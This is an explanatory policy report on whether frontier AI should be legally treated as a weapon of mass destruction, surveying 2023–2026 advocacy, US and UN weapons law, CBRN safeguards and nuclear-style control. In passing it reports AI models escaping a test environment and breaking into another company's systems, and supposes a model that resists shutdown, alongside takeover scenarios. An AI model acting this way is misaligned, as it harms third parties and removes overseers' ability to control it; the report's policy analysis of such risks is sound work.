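# Should Advanced AI Be Regulated as a Weapon of Mass Destruction? The Policy Dispute over Existential and Present Risks

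## What is the dispute about, and who takes part in it?

Anyone who drafts a law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide which harms it should prevent. AI already hurts people: fraudsters use it to imitate a relative's voice, employers screen applicants with software that discriminates, and teenagers make sexual images of classmates. Many researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies also fear much greater harms from systems now in development, such as an engineered epidemic or machines that escape human control. These concerns lead to different laws. A rule against discrimination in hiring binds the employer who uses the software, and a rejected applicant can sue. To prevent a machine from escaping human control, a law has to bind the few companies able to build one, and it has to work before anything goes wrong, because no court could repair the damage.

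The strictest proposal is to control the most advanced AI the way states control weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a legal category that mainly covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Several positions fall between that proposal and no new law, and their supporters do not divide neatly by party or industry.

### The basic terms

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. An example would be an AI system that permanently defeated every attempt to shut it down. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass death or very large damage from which humanity could recover; each statute sets its own threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) taking over the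 internet through a lasting network of hijacked machines and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Present harms* are those that AI systems already cause, such as sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; in mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so laws often set a threshold of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a threshold of 10^25 operations. An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 3, has trained parameters that anyone can download, copy and modify. Its developer cannot recall those copies, which matters for any scheme that depends on limiting who has the technology.

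Many sources call present harms "near-term" and contrast them with the "long-term" risk of extinction, which confuses how soon a harm comes with how severe it is. Amodei, writing in September 2026, worried that a swarm able to take over the internet could exist within 6 to 12 months, which would make it both near and catastrophic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in a Common Dreams opinion article. Damage to children's education, by contrast, could build up over decades and never become a catastrophe. If a legislator promises only to deal with near-term harms first, it is unclear whether that includes a cyberattack next year.

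### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 election

The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In September, The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk. No pause followed, which Max Tegmark, the FLI co-founder who organised the letter, blamed on a "race to the bottom" among the companies. Amodei has since argued that a pause made little sense at the time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause.

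In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI experts and other notable figures. The signatories agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to keep AI from causing human extinction, and should take that danger as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. They called for no particular law, which made it easy for people who favored very different policies to sign.

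FLI's next statement, on 22 October 2025, was more specific. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which FLI defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public clearly supported building it. *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (AFP, 2025) reports that more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities backed the call. AI Safety Newsletter, a publication of the Center for AI Safety, later put the number of signatories above 50,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national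 security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

FLI released a poll with the statement, in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark claimed, based on the 5 per cent, that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support that claim, since a person can dislike the absence of rules without having a view on superintelligence.

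In 2026 warnings began to come from inside the AI companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. About a week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The page listed 1,171 signatories at one point, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The employees wrote that AI companies believe they are close to automating AI research, that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible.

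Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. If the description is right, appeals to individual companies will achieve little, and only an enforceable agreement or a law can change the outcome.

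The letter asked only for the ability to slow down if the need arises, which is less than many headlines suggested. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that it did not demand a stop or a pause. The signatories disagreed with one another. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

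Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI faster, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that would have been catastrophic in a more capable system. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that it can be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

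President Trump responded on 14 September by calling warnings that AI might take over the world or destroy humanity a "hoax", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. He posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

Seven weeks later, in the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and they read it as an apparent mandate to act on AI. The mandate is vague, because the poll result combines AI with data centres. Before the vote, AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK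 conspiracy’* (2026) had described voters' worries as new data centres, lost jobs and children's education. Congress cannot tell from this evidence whether voters want a law to prevent human extinction.

### What the participants want

Supporters of a ban or of weapons-style control base their case on how much could be lost. In *Superintelligence*, a debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tegmark said superintelligence has a far greater downside than hydrogen bombs. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Sanders wants Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to negotiate an international ban. In The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times columnist defended the comparison with nuclear weapons and proposed an AI disarmament treaty between the US and China,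 but thinks attempts to regulate AI will probably fail.

However, a "ban" can be less strict than the word suggests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures. In the debate, Tegmark's model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A company would have to convince independent experts that its system's harms are acceptably small, and it would not get approval for a very powerful system unless it could show that it would keep the system under control.

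A second group also wants binding safety tests, but its members expect most frontier models to pass. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. It proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which would require the largest developers to be transparent, undergo independent evaluation and report incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

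Advocates of tests and advocates of a ban disagree mainly about whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe in the time available. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic draws others into the race by competing at the front. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead helps Anthropic raise the industry's standards but also accelerates the field.

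Others object because they want the law to put present harms first. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI companies already cause. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, takes a similar position but does not reject concern about extinction. She told MeriTalk that companies need stronger incentives to keep their systems from harming individuals, critical infrastructure and society, and that industry norms that put safety before speed should also protect individual rights. Some of the organisations most alarmed about extinction also work on present harms. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on a form for reporting AI harms, aimed at companion chatbots.

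People who see AI as an ordinary technology think both debates overstate how much new law it needs. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view when they described AI as "normal technology". Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, shares some of their scepticism, although he accepts that dangerous AI is physically possible. He argued against Tegmark that a ban needs a statutory definition of superintelligence, and that any workable definition would also cover systems people want, such as one that has solved the open problems of mathematics and reasons about law better than any lawyer. He also argued that researchers would have to build at least part of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and that a ban would let only an approved group do so, giving that group a dangerous monopoly.

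Ball's objection is strong against a flat prohibition but weaker against Tegmark's approval scheme, which names unacceptable harms and does not define superintelligence. Ball answered that no manufacturer can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators check an aircraft's parts and procedures against known standards rather than asking for proof that it will never crash.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, relies on existing law. In WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he tells AI companies to slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, and reminds them that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

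Some opponents of regulation argue that any American rule would give China an advantage. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". This argument is stronger against rules that bind only American companies than against an agreement that also binds China. Sanders and Amodei both want such an agreement for that reason, though it remains unclear whether anyone could verify it. Amodei accepts much of the opponents' premise. He does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the US and its allies, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands.

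The Trump administration has also restricted AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. The president objects more to new legal limits on his discretion than to government power over AI.

### Divided companies, divided parties

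Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's September essay, at least in general terms. Other chief executives were less supportive. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the July letter, although Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed it. Companies also disagree about open-weight models. Willison describes a statement from the same month that warned that models could be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, but insisted that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights.

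Critics distrust the companies that ask for regulation. Vice President JD Vance told reporters that their requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", and Sacks denied that their wish to slow down was purely altruistic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, while Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale until at least 2027. A commercial motive does not make a warning false, but it gives legislators a reason to check whether the rules a company proposes would burden its smaller competitors more than the company itself.

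Republicans are divided. Trump, Vance and Johnson resist new rules, while the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and Senator Ted Cruz have worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that, according to Common Dreams, would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Cruz still calls slowing AI down an "impossible endeavor". On the other side, Sanders and Casar want prohibition, while Trahan and Klobuchar want supervised development. Since the election, some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

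Democrats and Republicans still cooperate on a smaller scale. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has Democratic and Republican chairs. They also cite a report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to include audits for recursive self-improvement and leave room for stricter state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. House leaders of both parties support export restrictions, a standard tool of weapons control. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have each backed adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

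## Could an AI model be a weapon of mass destruction in law?

No frontier model counts as a weapon of mass destruction under current legal definitions. The United Nations' 1948 definition could cover a future system, but the main American criminal statute would need to be amended to do so. Even a new definition would change less than its supporters tend to expect, because the best-known weapons treaties apply to named kinds of weapons rather than to weapons of mass destruction in general.

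### The UN and US definitions

In 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments passed a resolution setting out which weapons lay outside its remit, since a separate commission was dealing with atomic energy. The resolution listed atomic explosive weapons, weapons that use radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons on the list.

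The commission had also heard a broader proposal. According to TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, the US adviser Franklin A. Lindsay wanted the category to include "any instrument or invention" that could destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. That definition might cover some future AI system, but it would also cover a large dam. The commission's final text kept the word "weapons".

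The resolution marked the boundary between two committees and prohibits nothing. Diplomats have treated it as the standard definition of WMD ever since. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, still votes every few years on a resolution against new types of WMD that uses the 1948 comparison. BelTA's *В ООН принята резолюция Беларуси* (2026), a report from the Belarusian state news agency, says that 177 states voted for the latest version this autumn. A government could therefore raise frontier AI in the First Committee as a new type of WMD, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

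The American definition is a list. Section 2332a of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, the federal criminal code, covers:

- any "destructive device", which another section defines to include bombs, grenades, mines and many rockets;
- any weapon "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury" through toxic chemicals;
- any weapon involving a biological agent, a toxin or a vector (an organism or molecule that carries the agent to its victim);
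- any weapon designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life.

The section makes it a crime to use such a weapon without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The penalty is imprisonment for any term up to life, and if someone dies, the offender can be sentenced to death.

The statute requires no minimum number of victims. After the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured more than 200, federal prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a weapon of mass destruction. The Department of Justice's *Suspect in Boston Marathon Attack Charged* (2013) identifies the weapon as an improvised explosive device. Tsarnaev and his brother had packed explosives into pressure cookers. A homemade bomb is thus a WMD in American criminal law, although it would not rank with the atomic bomb under the UN formula.

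Despite this breadth, a court is unlikely to stretch the statute to cover AI. When Congress found the list's wording too narrow, it amended the list itself, replacing "poison gas" with the present clause on toxic chemicals in 1996 and "disease organism" with agents, toxins and vectors in 2002. The Supreme Court has also read a related statute, the chemical weapons law, narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used that law against a woman who spread toxic chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, and the Court held that it did not cover such an ordinary crime.

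### Applying the definitions to a frontier model

A frontier model is a large file of numbers that computers use to generate text, code and instructions for other programs. To meet either definition, it must first be a weapon. Neither definition explains that word, which ordinarily means an object that someone makes or uses to hurt people. Companies build general-purpose models for other reasons. But a prosecutor could argue that a model becomes a weapon when someone directs it against a hospital's life-support equipment, as a car does when a driver aims it at a crowd. The argument would cover only that use and would not make every copy of the model a weapon, just as an attack with one car does not change the legal status of cars.

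The American definitions also depend on purpose. The radiation clause covers only weapons designed to do the harm, and the chemicals clause covers only those designed or intended to do it. The definition of a destructive device excludes anything neither designed nor redesigned for use as a weapon. A military could build an AI system that meets such a requirement, but a system that escaped its developers' control would not meet it, however many people it killed, because nobody had meant it to kill. Yet loss of control is one of the main reasons people give for wanting to regulate AI like a weapon.

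The American definition also limits the means of killing. It lists explosives and some other munitions, chemicals, biological agents and radiation, while a model produces text, code and commands. If a model shut down a power grid in winter, the victims would die of cold, which is not on the list. If it helped someone design a virus, the weapon would be the virus, which the statute already covers. Congress used a looser test in a law on preparing for WMD attacks, 50 U.S.C. 2302, which covers a weapon or device that "has the capability" to kill or seriously injure a significant number of people. That test would remove the difficulty about purpose, but the deaths or injuries must still come from chemicals, disease or radiation.

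The case for classification is strongest under the UN's clause on future weapons, the only one that does not list specific means. It covers weapons whose destructive effect is comparable to that of an atomic bomb or a biological weapon. Whether a model that advises a human attacker meets this test depends on how much of the effect one attributes to the model, since the attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and skill. The comparison would be easier to make for a system that could plan an attack, acquire the means and carry it out alone, but that system would still have to count as a weapon. A later section covers the evidence on whether such systems exist or are close.

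To bring AI into the American statute, Congress would have to add a fifth item to the list and define it by what a system can do, because the existing tests of purpose and means exclude AI. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) shows how hard such a definition is to draft. The paper rejects training compute as the measure and defines AI weaponization as the intentional use of an AI system, or its "objective immediate capability", to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to materially facilitate such effects. This covers a small model that someone has adapted for attacks, which a compute threshold would miss. But it would be far too wide as a definition of a weapon of mass destruction, because it sets no minimum scale of harm and the words on facilitation could include software that plans an army's fuel deliveries.

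Adding AI to section 2332a without further changes would also have an absurd result. Because the section protects property as well as people, a teenager who used a frontier model to break into a company's computers might have used a weapon of mass destruction, and could face life in prison. A sensible amendment would need a threshold of deaths or damage, which the current statute lacks.

AI built into a weapon already on the lists is a separate matter. A drone that sprays nerve agent is a chemical weapon whether a person or a model steers it. Arms control specialists mostly treat AI as something that affects existing weapons. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), for example, deal separately with AI in military systems, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear decision-making. The General Assembly took a similar approach in 2025 when it adopted a new text on the risks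 of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

### What the label would bring

Even if states agreed that some AI models are weapons of mass destruction, few treaties would apply to them, because few use that general category. Two that do are the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which has a similar rule for the ocean floor. The first effect of the label would therefore be to ban such models from satellites and the seabed.

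The stronger duties depend on the type of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons, and it also bans their use, requires states to destroy their stocks and sets up an international inspectorate. Both treaties forbid states to help anyone else obtain these weapons. A government that gave another country an AI system to help it make nerve gas would therefore already break the law, without any change in how the law classifies AI.

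The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits who may have nuclear weapons. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. An AI version would need a similar cut-off date and list of permitted owners, and most owners of advanced AI today are companies.

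Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials, equipment and technology through physical protection, border checks and export rules. Related technology includes any on a state's control list that could be used to design or produce such weapons. If a state put an AI model on its list because the model could help design a pathogen, it could therefore argue that the resolution already requires it to guard the model. This untested reading does not require the model itself to be a weapon. If the resolution did treat frontier models as weapons, the companies that built them would be non-state actors and would need a government's lawful authority to keep them.

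The label could also let a government cite a serious AI-enabled attack as grounds for a nuclear threat. In its published nuclear doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks with nuclear "or other types of weapons of mass destruction."

### Why a possession ban fits badly

The chemical and biological weapons treaties cover materials that also have peaceful uses. Water companies use chlorine, and vaccine laboratories grow dangerous germs. The treaties therefore restrict these materials according to purpose. A state may hold a toxic chemical for permitted purposes as long as the type and amount are consistent with them. The amount is useful evidence of purpose, because no vaccine programme needs a tonne of cultured anthrax.

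Possessing an AI model is not evidence of a harmful purpose, because a hospital can summarise patients' records with the same model that a terrorist uses to plan an attack, and each needs only one copy. A ban on possession would therefore take the model away from the hospital too. If the model runs on the developer's computers, as most of the strongest do, its users don't possess it, and the ban would apply only to the developer. If the model is open-weight, the ban would apply to everyone who had downloaded it, most of them for lawful purposes, and the state would have to find the files on private machines.

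The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) considered a ban on all military uses of AI infeasible because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, but thought states could prohibit or regulate specific military uses. A ban on possession might still work for a narrow target, such as a version of a model trained only to design toxins, because it would have few lawful users to object and its purpose would be clear from its training.

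### Three proposals that share a slogan

People who say that AI should be regulated like a weapon of mass destruction may be asking for any of three different laws, and the objections to one often do not apply to the others.

*Classification* would declare certain AI systems weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "weaponized AI is a weapon of mass destruction" (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Mind Matters (2020) argued that a ban on malicious AI can work only if states first agree that such AI is a WMD. It proposed a meeting of experts modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. It reasoned that states have kept treaties on WMD and ignored treaties on lesser weapons such as landmines. States' compliance has been more mixed than that. The Soviet Union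 ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. But states have largely respected the ban on blinding lasers, which the law treats as conventional weapons.

*Nuclear-style control* would apply methods from nuclear law, such as licences, inspections, secrecy and export limits, to advanced AI without deciding whether it is a weapon. Nuclear law is not limited to weapons either, since the US Atomic Energy Act also governs power stations. Supporters usually argue from the size of the danger. When asked in September whether he equated AI with nuclear weapons, Senator Sanders replied that the danger was "probably greater" (Gulf News, *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*). His bill with Representative Casar would permanently ban superintelligence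 and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. The ban would be stricter than nuclear law, which allows licensed civilian use, but it would not depend on a finding that any model is a weapon.

*CBRN safeguards* would regulate only an AI system's capacity to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a law might require developers to measure that capacity, block dangerous answers and protect the model from theft. It can take its definitions from existing weapons law. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), for instance, cites the definitions article of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Several laws already contain triggers based on this kind of capacity, but these triggers don't cover cyberattacks or loss of control unless the legislature adds them.

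A report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI warned of two kinds of catastrophic risk, "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling", according to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024). If an AI system could itself cause destruction on the scale of a WMD, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse would be too narrow. If the danger is that people will use AI to make known weapons, those safeguards address it directly and burden lawful users much less than a licensing system for all advanced AI.

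Suppose a company trains a model that reliably refuses to help with weapons but sometimes resists being shut down. The model would satisfy a law limited to CBRN safeguards. Under nuclear-style control, the company would probably need a licence, which a regulator could refuse because the model resists shutdown. Under a weapon-of-mass-destruction classification, the outcome would depend on whether the model is a weapon, which has little to do with the danger it poses.

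### Are swarms of autonomous weapons WMD?

The narrower claim that autonomous weapons could count as weapons of mass destruction has a better legal basis. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. Because its maker designs it to kill or destroy, it passes the tests that a general-purpose model fails. The remaining question is whether it can kill or destroy on a large enough scale to qualify.

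The World Economic Forum (2022) published the argument that large numbers of autonomous weapons amount to WMD. Companies could already fly displays of more than 3,000 small drones under central control. Fully autonomous quadcopters still had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry their computers and power supply, but low-power chips with built-in AI could lead to weapons only a few centimetres wide. A million of those would fit in a standard shipping container. If one in ten killed someone, 100,000 people would die, which is within the range of estimates for Hiroshima.

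One objection is that numbers alone do not make a weapon of mass destruction. A million rifles can kill a million people, but the law still treats rifles as conventional weapons. The usual reply, the argument from scalable killing, points to a real difference in how many attackers are needed. A million rifles need a million people to fire them, and those people can refuse, desert or get caught. A few people could launch a million autonomous weapons, much as a few people can launch a nuclear missile.

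The argument is weaker on the facts. The World Economic Forum article described a possible future weapon, and a container holds at most a few thousand drones of the size the article said full autonomy then required. Small drones have short ranges, and walls, nets and closed windows stop many of them. A swarm could also choose its victims, whereas a nuclear explosion kills everyone nearby. Some would say this sets swarms apart from WMD, but an attacker could use the same ability to kill only the members of one ethnic group. A very large lethal swarm could meet the UN formula, but a single autonomous drone could not. This makes the category awkward to enforce, because a drone's legal status would change when its owner bought enough of them. The World Economic Forum article therefore asks states to stop non-state actors from converting civilian products into very large numbers of weapons.

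American criminal law covers small drones on different grounds. A drone that carries a bomb includes a destructive device, so a person who attacked a crowd with one could face the same charge as Tsarnaev. The charge would depend on the explosive, not on whether software or a person chose the target.

States negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but that states have not agreed on specific prohibitions. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin write that the discussions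 expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 failed to approve negotiations on a binding treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in the First Committee. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the arms producers opposed to regulation. These governments would presumably also resist a WMD label. A Hoover Institution analysis lists further obstacles, including that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon and that compliance is hard to verify when the algorithms also have civilian uses.

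### What criminal law already punishes

A person who uses AI to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon commits serious crimes under existing American law. Section 175 of Title 18 punishes anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It includes attempts, threats and conspiracies, so the police can act before an attacker releases anything. Section 229 does the same for chemical weapons, section 831 covers the unlawful handling of nuclear material, and section 2332h prohibits making or possessing weapons that release dangerous radiation. These sections don't mention AI, but they still apply to people who use it. If a defendant learned from a chatbot how to grow a pathogen, the chat logs would be evidence of intent.

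Section 842(p) covers instruction, so it comes closest to what a chatbot does. It forbids teaching how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information on how to do so, with the intent that someone use the knowledge in a federal crime of violence. It also forbids giving such instruction to someone the instructor knows is planning such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Prosecutors alleged that Tsarnaev had downloaded an al-Qaeda magazine with bomb-making instructions. The magazine's publishers wanted readers to carry out attacks, which is the intent the section requires.

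An AI model cannot commit the offence because it is not a legal person. The company behind it is a legal person but will rarely have the required intent, since it normally neither wants its product to assist an attack nor knows what a particular user is planning. Knowing in general that some users are dangerous would probably not be enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because they knew that the Islamic State used their ordinary services. A company would face much greater legal risk if its staff read a user's plan and kept helping.

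Existing law therefore deals fairly well with malicious users, as long as the threat of prison deters them or the police find out in time. It does much less about a developer who carelessly releases a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A legislature could close that gap by requiring the developer to test and secure the model before release. A system that killed people without any human intending it would pose a different problem, because sections 175 and 842(p) both require a defendant with a guilty mind.

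## Is advanced AI enough like nuclear weapons to be controlled like them?

A government can use the methods of nuclear control on AI without calling any model a weapon. The case for doing so depends on whether the reasons those methods worked for uranium and plutonium also apply to AI, not on how the law defines a weapon. Those reasons apply fairly well while a company is training a model, because training takes large amounts of scarce hardware, but they apply badly once other people can download the model.

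### The case for nuclear-style control

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, accused governments of a double standard in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* (August 2026). No company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon, he wrote, and the United States was fighting a war to keep Iran from getting one. Even civilian nuclear work requires licences and inspections. Yet governments let private companies race to develop a technology that its own makers compare with such weapons. Daalder concluded that states should own advanced AI as well as control it, and he suggested that the European Union buy Anthropic, which he admitted sounds outlandish.

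Daalder's argument assumes that advanced AI is about as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, and that states would be safer owners than companies. His evidence for the danger is the July incidents, in which models under test attacked other companies' systems, and the testimony of AI developers, above all Amodei. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared today's models with cars, aircraft and medicines, which can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wrote that a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. Daalder's conclusion leaves out this distinction between present and future systems. Until that time comes, Amodei wants rules modelled on those for aviation.

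The claim about ownership is even weaker. Private companies own most American nuclear power stations and run them under government licences. If the law treated AI companies the same way, they would be licensed and inspected but would keep their property.

Amodei's position assumes that somebody will notice when AI stops resembling aircraft, and that governments will then act in time. He gives reason to doubt that they will, complaining that Congress can take several years to pass a law and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He therefore asks governments to prepare now for stronger measures, but doesn't specify what evidence should trigger them.

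Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. It is one of 43 scholarly works that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The paper proposes deterring rival states from seizing dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their AI infrastructure. It also proposes making the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The last of these is *nonproliferation*, the policy of keeping a dangerous technology in few hands. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium needed for nuclear bombs. Developers would protect their models' weights (the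 trained parameters) from theft and build in safeguards against misuse.

The plan makes sense only if AI would let terrorists kill on a scale they can't now, if this ability depends on chips and model weights that can be guarded, and if rival powers would rather work together to keep it from terrorists. The plan leaves the leading companies free to keep developing AI.

### What nuclear control consists of

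Most states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, the nuclear-weapon states promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, keeps accounts of the nuclear material in each country and inspects for missing material using seals, cameras, site visits and environmental samples. It cannot stop exports, which governments control through their own laws and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

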